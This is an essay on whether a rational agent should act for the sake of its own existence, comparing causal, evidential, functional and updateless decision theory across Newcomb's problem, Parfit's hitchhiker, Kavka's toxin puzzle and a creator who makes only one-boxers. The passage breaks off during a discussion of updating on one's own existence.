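# Whether a rational agent should count its own possible existence as a reason to act

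## The question, and three ways an act can bear on an outcome

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Philosophers have built some cases in which whether an agent survives, or ever comes to exist, seems to depend on a choice the agent makes only afterwards. Suppose a creator makes only those people he expects to give up money when he asks for it. A person who then hears the request has to decide whether owing their existence to that prediction is a reason to pay.

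The question takes three forms, which differ in whose existence is at stake and when. An agent may ask whether to act in order to have come into existence, even though it already exists. It may ask whether to act in order to exist later, as a traveller stranded in a desert might when a driver rescues only people he expects to pay him once they are safe. And it may ask whether to help bring about an artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody has built yet, because of the good the AI might do or the harm it might do to people who had not helped.

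It makes sense to pay now for a benefit that does not exist yet if the payment helps bring it about, as when a person buys a train ticket on Monday for a journey on Friday. Little changes if the benefit is existence. If a smoke alarm costs $20 and lowers the buyer's chance of dying in a fire by one in 100,000, a buyer who values staying alive at $5 million should be willing to pay up to $50 for it. Someone who gives money to a laboratory that may later build a useful machine can reason the same way, however long the wait, by discounting the benefit for uncertainty. The dispute is about cases where the causal link is missing. A person who already exists cannot cause their own creation by paying for it now, and a rescued traveller cannot cause a rescue that is over.

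An act can bear on an outcome in three ways. It can cause the outcome, as buying the ticket does. It can be evidence of the outcome without causing it. In an example from *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an essay on these problems, people who go to the doctor are more likely than others to have a horrible disease, but staying at home doesn't make anyone healthier. Or the act and the outcome can both follow from the same reasoning, as when two people in different cities work the same sum and write down the same number. In daily life, an act is mostly evidence of the things it causes and of little else that matters, so nobody has to say which of these links counts.

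### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for separating them is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets it on a game show. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The contestant may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor, someone or something that fixes part of the outcome by forecasting the agent's choice. Yesterday she forecast what the contestant would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left the box empty if she expected two-boxing. The contestant knows all this and is 99% confident that the forecast was right, whichever choice he makes. He also knows that nothing he does now can alter the forecast.

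One way to value the two options is to ask how much money the contestant should expect on learning that he has taken each of them:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values acts in this way, and by its lights the choice is not close. Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or already absent. Let *p* be the contestant's probability that the million is there. His choice cannot affect it, so the same *p* belongs in both sums:

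- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *p*. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever state the world is in. Kment adds a related argument that some philosophers find still more compelling. If the contestant could look inside the opaque box, he would take both boxes whether he saw a million or nothing. He knows this without looking, so it seems perverse not to do what he would do if he were better informed.

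Dominance arguments work only when the state of the world is independent of the act, however. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this with a bad argument for taking up smoking. Either you will get cancer or you will not, and in either case you may as well have had the pleasure of smoking, so you should smoke. The argument fails because smoking affects whether you get cancer. Everyone agrees that dominance requires independence, but the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" means. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but far from evidentially independent of it.

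The puzzle arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability *q* of a correct forecast satisfies *q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000, or *q* > 0.5005. This makes the problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays with the same title, Spencer suggests that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

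### Four theories and four meanings of "if"

The theories in dispute all value an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability on the supposition that the agent does the act, then adding up the results. They differ in how they interpret that supposition. They include EDT, CDT and two newer theories, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT).

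| Theory | Rule | What "if I do this" means |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Choose the act whose effects are best, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. | Suppose something set my act to this and left the past alone. |
| EDT | Choose the act that, once you learn you have done it, gives you reason to expect the best outcome. | Suppose I learn that I do this. |
| FDT | Choose as if settling the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is carried out. | Suppose my procedure gives this answer, here and everywhere else it runs. |
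| UDT | Follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. | Suppose I am an agent whose rule for all situations includes doing this here. |

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the rules as formulas that differ in a few symbols. Let *U* be utility, *D* the decision, *d* a particular act and *Obs* whatever the agent has observed. EDT ranks acts by E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*], the expected utility given that the act is *d* and the agent has observed *Obs*. CDT ranks them by E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*]. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an outside intervention that sets the act to *d* and cuts it off from whatever would normally have produced it. The act is then no evidence about the agent's character or, therefore, about the forecast,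 so the chance of the million is the same for every act and doesn't affect the ranking.

Philosophers often express the causal reading with counterfactuals instead. On the usual account, we work out what would happen if the contestant took one box by imagining a world whose history matches the actual one until just before the choice, when a small change leads him to take one box. Yesterday's forecast is part of that shared history, so it stays the same.

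EDT and CDT each have a case in which their recommendation looks wrong. For EDT it is the smoking lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of CDT smokes, since abstaining does not prevent the cancer. A follower of EDT apparently abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. This looks like a mistake, since abstaining cannot change whether the agent has the lesion.

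Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the lesion can affect the choice only through the agent's desires. An agent who notices the urge to smoke already has evidence of having the lesion, and smoking adds no more. The defence weakens if people cannot always detect their own urges. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* offers a repair. An agent who decides on abstract decision-theoretic grounds is not deciding as ordinary smokers do, so the statistics about ordinary smokers do not carry over. That seems a fair reply for most realistic versions of the case. If one stipulates that the lesion shapes the abstract reasoning too, the case becomes Newcomb's problem with a gene in the predictor's place, and abstaining no longer looks so silly.

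The problem for CDT comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, and it bears closely on choices about a past that the agent cannot affect. In Kment's version, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each option is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, made it inevitable that she would keep it down. Raising her arm pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Since she cannot influence yesterday, CDT assigns the proposition one fixed probability *p*, which makes raising her arm worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down worth 11*p* − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising it, which is worth $9 more whatever *p* is. Yet if she raises her arm, the proposition is false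 and she is bound to lose $1, and if she keeps it down, the proposition is true and she is bound to win $1.

Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down. He proposes combining the two theories. An agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, use CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two verdicts by how likely she thinks each assumption is. Whether or not this proposal is right, the example shows that it isn't always safe to ignore the past on the grounds that it is fixed.

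FDT is a more radical proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask the agent to think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and to choose the output that would be best, given every place where something computes that function. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. They match because they compute the same function, a link Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence".

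A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins illustrates the link. Two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A follower of CDT defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's, and her twin defects for the same reason. A follower of FDT reasons that she and her twin will make the same choice because they are carrying out the same reasoning, so she cooperates, which is better for both than defecting together. Newcomb's predictor differs from the twin only in having an accurate model of the agent instead of being a copy of her, so the FDT agent one-boxes. She also smokes in the lesion case, where the correlation is merely statistical because the lesion contains no model of her and computes nothing that she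 computes.

EDT gives the same answer as FDT about the twins and about Newcomb's boxes, so it matters whether FDT's distinction between predictors and lesions is real or arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test that even a follower of CDT can apply. Suppose she can precommit, binding herself in advance to an act she might later have no reason to do. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she is offered a commitment to take one box, and before the cancer spreads, she is offered a commitment not to smoke. She would accept the first, because it causes the million to be in the box, and decline the second, because it would deny her a pleasure without preventing the cancer. The cases therefore differ by CDT's own standards. This does not show that an agent who never made the commitment should act as though she had.

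FDT also has a serious problem. If the agent's function outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, so to weigh the alternative she must imagine a mathematical truth being false. Nobody has a settled account of how to do that. Relatedly, it is unclear how alike two procedures must be to count as one. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. This is plausible if the predictor simulates the agent in detail, but much less clear if the predictor relies on a rough generalisation about people of a certain type, as a creator or a driver might easily do.

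### When the agent can see into both boxes

UDT instead changes the moment from which the agent judges. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. Updating means revising one's probabilities in light of what one has learned, which can include the fact that one exists. Agents who follow CDT or EDT update first and then choose. An agent who follows UDT picks the policy that looked best before updating, then carries out the part that applies to its situation. Wei Dai developed the idea in online discussions with Yudkowsky and others, and Yudkowsky and Soares name his 2009 work among the forerunners of FDT.

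In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing relevant before choosing, so updating makes no difference. Updating does matter in a variant with two transparent boxes, the first of which holds $1,000. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees the money in both boxes.

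CDT again favours taking both boxes, for the same reason as before, and this time EDT does too. EDT favoured taking one box earlier because doing so was evidence that the opaque box held the money. An agent who can see the money already knows it is there, so the choice provides no further evidence. When the agent sees that the box is full, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000.

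The expected payoffs look different if they are calculated before the agent walks in. With the prediction still 99% accurate, there are two policies to compare. One is to take only the second box if the agent sees the million in it, and both boxes if the agent sees that it is empty. The other is to take both boxes in either case.

- One box if it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
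- Both boxes always: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows UDT therefore doesn't take the $1,000, even though she can see the million that is already hers. Nor does an agent who follows FDT as MacDermott and colleagues define it. Their formula for FDT is E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)], in which *D̃* stands for the agent's decision rule and there is no longer a term for observations. They use "updatelessness" to mean not conditioning on what one has seen, and they point out that a version of CDT that chose among rules without updating would also one-box here. The predictor could read the agent's rule, so intervening on the rule changes the forecast by ordinary causation. In this problem, the agent gets the million because she doesn't update. The case of the twins is different because it requires the idea that a single function determines both choices.

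Small changes in the set-up can increase the loss. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* describes a predictor who rewards agents that would take one box no matter what they saw. The best policy is then always to take one box, even though about one time in a hundred the agent will get an empty box and leave $1,000 in plain view. Defenders of UDT accept this loss because the policy pays well on average. Critics think the agent is simply throwing money away, and their complaint has some weight because the loss is certain by the time the agent suffers it.

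The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is the closer model for the existence cases, where survival or existence takes the place of the million. If a creator makes only agents who would pay, an agent deciding whether to pay already knows that it exists, just as the agent in the transparent version already sees the million. The existence problem has no opaque version, because an agent that was never created cannot face the choice.

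### The argument from riches

The best-known argument for one-boxing is a taunt: "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" If a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers play Newcomb's original game, about 99 of the one-boxers leave with $1 million, while about 99 of the two-boxers leave with $1,000. Both groups want only money. A theory of rational choice seems mistaken if its followers reliably end up with less of what they want.

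Two-boxers accept the figures but reply that the game rewards irrationality, an argument Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 work. Two-boxers point out that the predictor offered the two groups different choices. Nearly every two-boxer could take either nothing or $1,000, and took the $1,000. Nearly every one-boxer could take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and took the $1,000,000. On this view, one-boxers ended up richer because they were lucky enough to be offered better options, even though nearly all of them gave up $1,000 by their choice.

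A follower of CDT can agree that a two-boxer would have liked to be a one-boxer when the forecast was made, so pointing this out doesn't refute her view. She can also pay beforehand for a drug or a contract that turns her into a one-boxer. Similarly, a large reward for holding false beliefs about geography might make them worth acquiring, but it wouldn't make them true.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the charge of rigging seriously and give a clear example of a rigged problem. In it, a predictor pays only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These people would grow rich, but nobody would take this as evidence for the theory. That predictor pays people for how they choose, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whether they decide by FDT, by EDT or on a whim.

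This answers the comparison with the alphabet, but it doesn't prove that one-boxing is rational. The two sides disagree about which people to compare. Among people who faced the same boxes with the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer, but among people who faced the same predictor, one-boxers are much richer. Insisting on the first comparison assumes that an agent should hold the contents fixed when weighing its options, as CDT requires, and insisting on the second assumes that it should not. So the argument from riches mostly restates the disagreement. Still, someone who adopted EDT because one-boxers end up rich has the same reason to move on to FDT or UDT, since followers of EDT end up poor in the game with transparent boxes.

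Professional philosophers disagree. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, polls them periodically. Its latest *Survey Results*, for 2020, put two-boxing at 39.0%, one-boxing at 31.2% and other answers at 30.8% among the 1,071 people who answered the question. Another 714, or 40% of all respondents, skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to say. Decision theorists were less divided. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favoured two-boxing and 21% favoured one-boxing.

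## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying for a rescue that has already happened

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man stops the only other driver in the area and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can get the money. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he already knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell that his promise is a lie, and she leaves him in the desert.

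He can't solve this by simply deciding to pay because, Parfit argues, nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he did sincerely decide to pay, he would no longer be someone who never acts against his own interests, and that change would save him.

Yudkowsky and Soares put figures on the case. Their traveller values her life at $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose that dying in the desert counts as zero and that the driver is wrong equally often about people who would pay and people who would not. The two policies are then worth:

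- Pay in town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010
- Refuse in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

The fee is so small compared with the value of a life that paying would still be better if the driver were a much worse judge of character. If a driver rescued 60% of the people who would pay and 59% of those who would not, paying would have an expected value of $599,400 and refusing $590,000. An online encyclopaedia entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, also says that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough. The case is therefore much more realistic than Newcomb's problem.

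Now suppose the traveller is in town and the driver has no way to make her pay. Under CDT she should refuse, because nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert, and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000 instead of $999,000. EDT has the same implication, as it did when the contestant could see into both boxes. She already knows that the driver took her, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Travellers who follow either theory can foresee, while still in the desert, that they will refuse. They cannot honestly say that they will pay, so 99 times out of 100 they die.

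Under FDT she should pay, because the driver was predicting the answer that her decision procedure now gives. Her chance of rescue is 99% if that answer is "pay" and 1% if it is "refuse". She should also pay under UDT, because paying is the policy with the higher expected value, $989,010.

Many people think it is rational to pay the driver. Yet the most common view of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is that one should take both, although the two cases have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because each story makes different things vivid, and perhaps because refusing the driver means cheating someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are unreliable and argue for giving up the $1,000 in both cases. One could just as well conclude that it is rational to keep the money in both cases and that people would pay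 the driver out of ordinary decency. To test the decision theories, then, we have to suppose that the traveller feels no gratitude and doesn't care about fairness or her reputation.

### Whom to be, how to bind oneself and what to do

The traveller's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what disposition she should want to have, whether she should bind herself in the desert if she can, and what she should do in town if nothing binds her.

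Nobody disputes that she should want to be the sort of person who pays, or that she should precommit if she can. CDT itself favours binding oneself before the forecast, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, a contract enforceable in court is worth $979,010 to her, the difference in value between the two policies.

The dispute is over the traveller who reaches town with no contract and can do as she likes. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz explains why a bound traveller's behaviour doesn't show what the free one should do. A traveller who binds herself, in his sense, turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. She pays when she gets to town, but she doesn't decide to pay. Schwarz allows that an ideally rational agent might need the capacity to bind itself, but he denies that an agent who lacks this capacity, or who never used it,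 could rationally choose to do what the automaton does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that she could, and they offer three arguments. First, if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, which saves the trouble and expense of arranging it. Second, economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving new information. A follower of EDT violates this principle, because she would pay if she had to authorise the fee before learning whether the driver had taken her. Paying would then be good news, and she would be rescued more often. Third, they observe that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

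The remark about the daughter is hard to resist, but it concerns which disposition to want, and a follower of CDT already agrees about that. The argument about information has more force against EDT, but a defender of refusing can reply that the harm comes from the driver knowing how the traveller will use the information. People often do worse because others can foresee what they will know. The dispute is still over whether "it was rational to bind myself" implies "it is rational to act as though I had". Yudkowsky and Soares do point out a real awkwardness in CDT. By its standards, an agent should abandon CDT for future predictions but keep following it in any problem already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and say that it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

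### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle with the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem but without its moral overtones. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend a retaliation that it would have no reason to carry out. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind and not drink it.

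She would gladly be ill for a day to get $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will bring her only the illness. Kavka concluded that a rational person would foresee that she would not drink, and so could not intend to. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, says Kavka drew one moral about the nature of intention and another about what happens when "reasons for intending and reasons for acting" diverge. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reports that philosophers generally think the puzzle reveals some limit on the intentions we can form by deliberating, but disagree about what the limit is.

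Nobody in this story has saved anyone's life, and nobody loses anything if the woman doesn't drink the toxin. Many people who find it obvious that the traveller should pay will find it equally obvious that she shouldn't drink, which suggests that their judgment about the traveller rests partly on gratitude.

The puzzle also reveals an assumption in the hitchhiker's arithmetic. The billionaire rewards a state of mind, and so, strictly speaking, does a driver who detects lies. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believes that she will pay is not lying, so the driver rescues her, and she can then keep her $1,000. The figure of $10,000 for refusing holds only if travellers know their own future conduct well enough for the driver to read it in their faces. FDT's advice rests on the same assumption. FDT recommends drinking the toxin if the woman's intention at midnight reflects what she will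 choose in the afternoon. But if she can intend to drink and then dependably change her mind, her choice makes no difference to what the billionaire detects, and FDT recommends pouring the toxin away.

### Does a good plan make its last step rational?

David Gauthier argued that the woman should drink. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each does better if they harvest together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. If he judges each act only by its effects from that moment on, he will not return it. His neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity, knows this and leaves him to harvest alone.

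Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He thinks we should assess ways of deliberating, counting everything they do for the agent's life, including the options they open up. A farmer whose way of deliberating would lead him to keep his word can give a sincere assurance, and this gets him the help. So his way of deliberating is rational. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so returning the help is rational even though, by then, it only makes the farmer worse off.

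This doesn't commit Gauthier to keeping every promise. If a man rashly promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he must prepare for an important interview, he may break the promise. Gauthier's test is whether keeping an assurance leaves the agent better off than giving none would have done. A buyer who offers $100 for something worth $100 to him should therefore pay it, even if he learns that the seller would have taken $50, because otherwise sellers could never rely on his offers. The traveller easily passes the test, since she ends up with $999,000 if she pays and would probably be dead if she had given no sincere assurance. Carrying out a simple threat that has not worked fails the test, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if she had kept quiet.

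Gauthier offers a further case to those who think it mad to drink the toxin. Suppose the woman could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a timer would release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, the money would be well worth a wretched night. Gauthier argues that it would be better still for her to make up her mind to drink the toxin and then sleep comfortably. His opponents can agree that this would be better, if she could do it, but they deny that it gives her any reason to drink once she has the money.

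Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, develops this reply. He argues that a disposition can be good for us and rational to acquire, but still irrational to act on. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber recognises its effects and sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was an excellent idea. But while its effects last, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do nothing to persuade the robber, who already knows how the drug works, and it is very hard to believe that they are rational merely because they come from a state it was useful to be in.

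Parfit's other main example is closer to the hitchhiker. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other his slave. The second man can be free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. He manages it, and the threats stop. Then the man with the bomb forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The question is whether the second man should refuse, even though refusing will kill him.

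Gauthier at one time said that the man should ignore the threat. He later held that we need act on a disposition only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. The man's disposition seems to fail this condition, since it is about to get him killed. Parfit replies by adding that the man would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has still made the man's life go better on the whole, so he should apparently refuse to give up the coconut and be blown up, even though rescuers have arrived. Parfit was answering other statements of Gauthier's view, but the revised example also seems to be a problem for the test in *Assure and Threaten*, because the man would have died even sooner without his commitment.

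Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for us. That would save the man on the island, but it would also release the traveller from her promise, because her trustworthiness got her rescued in the desert and no longer benefits her at the cash machine. Parfit admits some appeal in continuing to act on a disposition that has served us well if it is a disposition to keep promises, but he sees none if it is a disposition to ignore threats. If Parfit is right, the appeal probably comes from what we think people owe each other, which this traveller doesn't care about.

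The philosopher David Lewis had made a related objection about nuclear deterrence. He thought it might be rational to intend to retaliate even if retaliating would not be. Gauthier answered that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. But as Parfit points out, the policy needs the intention or disposition to succeed, and the acts are unwelcome side effects. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, whether that claim rests on Gauthier's argument or on the idea that the intention is a kind of promise to oneself.

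These objections work against anyone who argues that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. They do less damage to FDT, whose followers claim that the driver's forecast depends on the choice the traveller is making. The man who burns his manuscripts is not a counterexample to FDT, because the drug causes the burning and the burning has no effect on what the robber does. The coconut case is harder for FDT. If the man with the bomb lapses only rarely, and if making an exception for lapses would encourage him to fake them, then the best policy is to ignore every threat, and a follower of FDT on the island would die too.

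### FDT as a theory of commitment

A recent proposal accepts most of Parfit's argument but tries to keep FDT's advice. It treats FDT as a theory of commitment and leaves the question of which acts are rational to CDT or EDT. Everyone agrees that the traveller should bind herself to pay if she can. Because people can't foresee every situation in which they would like to have bound themselves, the proposal says they should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. A traveller who had made this commitment before crossing the desert would pay at the cash machine, perhaps while admitting that paying was irrational. She would be an example of Parfit's "rational irrationality", and nobody would have to claim that her payment affected a rescue in the past.

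People seem able to bind themselves to some extent by making resolutions. Someone who tells herself at night to get up early often gets up, even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. Whether a resolution could hold when much more is at stake is a question for psychology. The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case that would strain anyone's resolve. In a version of it, an agent has to take one of two boxes. A predictor, now dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if he forecast that she would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She looks into the left-hand box and sees the bomb. Taking the right-hand box would mean a few hours of cleaning. The predictor gets such forecasts wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

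Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box and burn to death. If her life is valued at $1,000,000, always taking that box has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Critics regard this verdict as a refutation of FDT. The verdict is easier to understand on the commitment reading, where she binds herself to a good policy and accepts that it will, rarely, end in disaster. But accepting this reading also means conceding the critics' point, since she has an excellent reason to break her commitment if she can.

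The proposal is less useful to a traveller who reaches town without having made any commitment. She is already safe, and committing now would only cost her $1,000. Under FDT, she should pay anyway. Read as a theory of commitment, however, FDT implies only that she should have committed sooner, so the two readings give different advice.

It is also not obvious that everyone should make the general commitment. Schwarz describes a demon who finds out what people would do in Newcomb's problem, then offers them a different pair of boxes. She puts $1 million in the opaque box only for those who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, including followers of FDT, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Whether the commitment is worth making therefore depends on which predictors a person is likely to meet.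 A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons like this one are rare. That seems right, and it is a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing, so we may not need a new decision theory to explain why they keep promises.

A more serious difficulty is that a follower of CDT will bind herself only with respect to forecasts that her commitment can still influence. Suppose she makes the general commitment on Tuesday, and a driver rescues her on Wednesday based on an interview she gave on Monday. She would regard paying him as a pure loss, and on Tuesday she would have wanted to exclude such cases. Most people can ignore this exception, because hardly anyone has studied them closely enough to forecast how they would behave in a problem like this. But it matters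 for an agent whose creator made it based on such a forecast, because any commitment the agent makes comes after the forecast. The advantages of binding oneself beforehand therefore give it no reason to pay.

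## Prometheus: a creator who makes only those he expects to give up money

The 2011 post *You're in Newcomb's Box*, by HonoreDB on the online forum LessWrong, describes such a creator. A wise and trustworthy being named Omega shows you two boxes, A and B, with $100 in each. You may take both boxes or only Box B, and nothing else will follow from your choice. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus made you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos, and for each one he guessed whether the resulting person would take both boxes or only Box B in this situation. If he guessed only Box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman; otherwise he filed the blueprint away. His guesses were very accurate, but not perfect.

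The $100 in Box A corresponds to the driver's fee, and existence corresponds to the rescue. But the stranded traveller could have signed a contract in the desert if somebody had offered her one. Nobody can sign anything before they exist, so here a follower of CDT has no earlier moment when she both could bind herself and would want to.

Suppose that Prometheus is right 90% of the time about people of both kinds. Let *V* be the value the agent puts on existing, measured in dollars, with never having existed set at zero. (Whether such a comparison makes sense is a separate difficulty.) Judged as policies, before anyone knows which embryos Prometheus will create, the options are worth:

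- One box: 0.9 × (*V* + $100)
- Two boxes: 0.1 × (*V* + $200)

The first is larger whenever 0.8*V* is more than −$70, or *V* is more than −$87.50. The threshold is below zero because only people who exist collect any money, so even someone who slightly regretted existing could do better under the first policy. For someone who values existing at $1 million, the first policy is worth $900,090 and the second $100,020.

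HonoreDB accepts that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. For them *V* is roughly zero, and the one-box policy still does better, $90 to $20.

### What changes once the agent knows that it exists

These sums describe the choice as it looks from before the creation. The person Omega is talking to is standing in front of the boxes, and she can be certain that Prometheus created her. If she updates on that fact, the chances of 90% and 10% both become 100%:

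- One box: *V* + $100
- Two boxes: *V* + $200

*V* appears on both lines and cancels, leaving $200 against $100. CDT recommends taking both boxes because her choice cannot affect what Prometheus did before she was born. EDT also recommends taking both. Doing so would be good evidence that Prometheus misjudged her blueprint, but that mistake was in her favour and has no further consequences.

As with the transparent boxes, a follower of EDT has switched from one box to two. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) retells a story by the philosopher John Pollock that helps explain the switch. The predictor in the story bases his predictions on a gene. People with one variant tend to take one box, so he gives them the million, and people with the other variant find the opaque box empty. According to EDT, a contestant who doesn't know her variant has a reason to take one box, because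 doing so would be evidence that she has the favorable variant. If she takes a genetic test first, that reason disappears whatever the result, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about the money. Arif Ahmed defends the change of mind on the grounds that she faces a different problem after the test. In HonoreDB's case, existing is equivalent to getting the test result, so everyone who reaches the boxes already has it.

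The argument from riches, which favours one-boxing in Newcomb's game, also favours two-boxing here. If Prometheus has 100 blueprints of each kind, he creates 90 one-boxers, who leave with $100 each, and 10 two-boxers, who leave with $200 each. Among the living, the two-boxers are fewer but richer. Aris Katsaris, the most persistent defender of two-boxing in the discussion under HonoreDB's post, said that Prometheus was biased in favour of irrationality but that the two-boxers were still the ones who won. In Newcomb's game, we can see the two-boxers lose out when they leave with $1,000. Here the losers would be the 90 two-boxers who were never created, so nobody can observe them or ask whether they mind not existing.

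Nobody ever learns that Prometheus decided not to create them, whereas in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent may see that the box is empty and know that the predictor decided not to fill it. This removes one complaint against UDT, that a one-boxer may have to leave money behind while looking at an empty box. It also means that every person who gives up the $100 already exists, which is what she is supposedly paying for.

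### A dispute among the users of UDT

An agent who follows UDT uses the first pair of sums and takes only Box B, provided she does not update on her own existence. People who accept UDT have disagreed about whether she should update on it.

One commenter on HonoreDB's post argued that updating on one's own existence is dangerous because no counterpart of the agent can ever update on not existing. The commenter seems to be contrasting this with ordinary evidence. When someone looks out of the window to check for rain, she may raise or lower her estimate of a wet day, and if her estimates are sound, the possible revisions balance out on average. Evidence about one's own existence only comes in one direction. An agent who revises on it will always conclude that Prometheus has already chosen her, and most possible agents who reason this way will never exist. Another commenter made the related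 point that a consistent agent does what it would have bound itself to do while its existence was still undecided, had it been able to.

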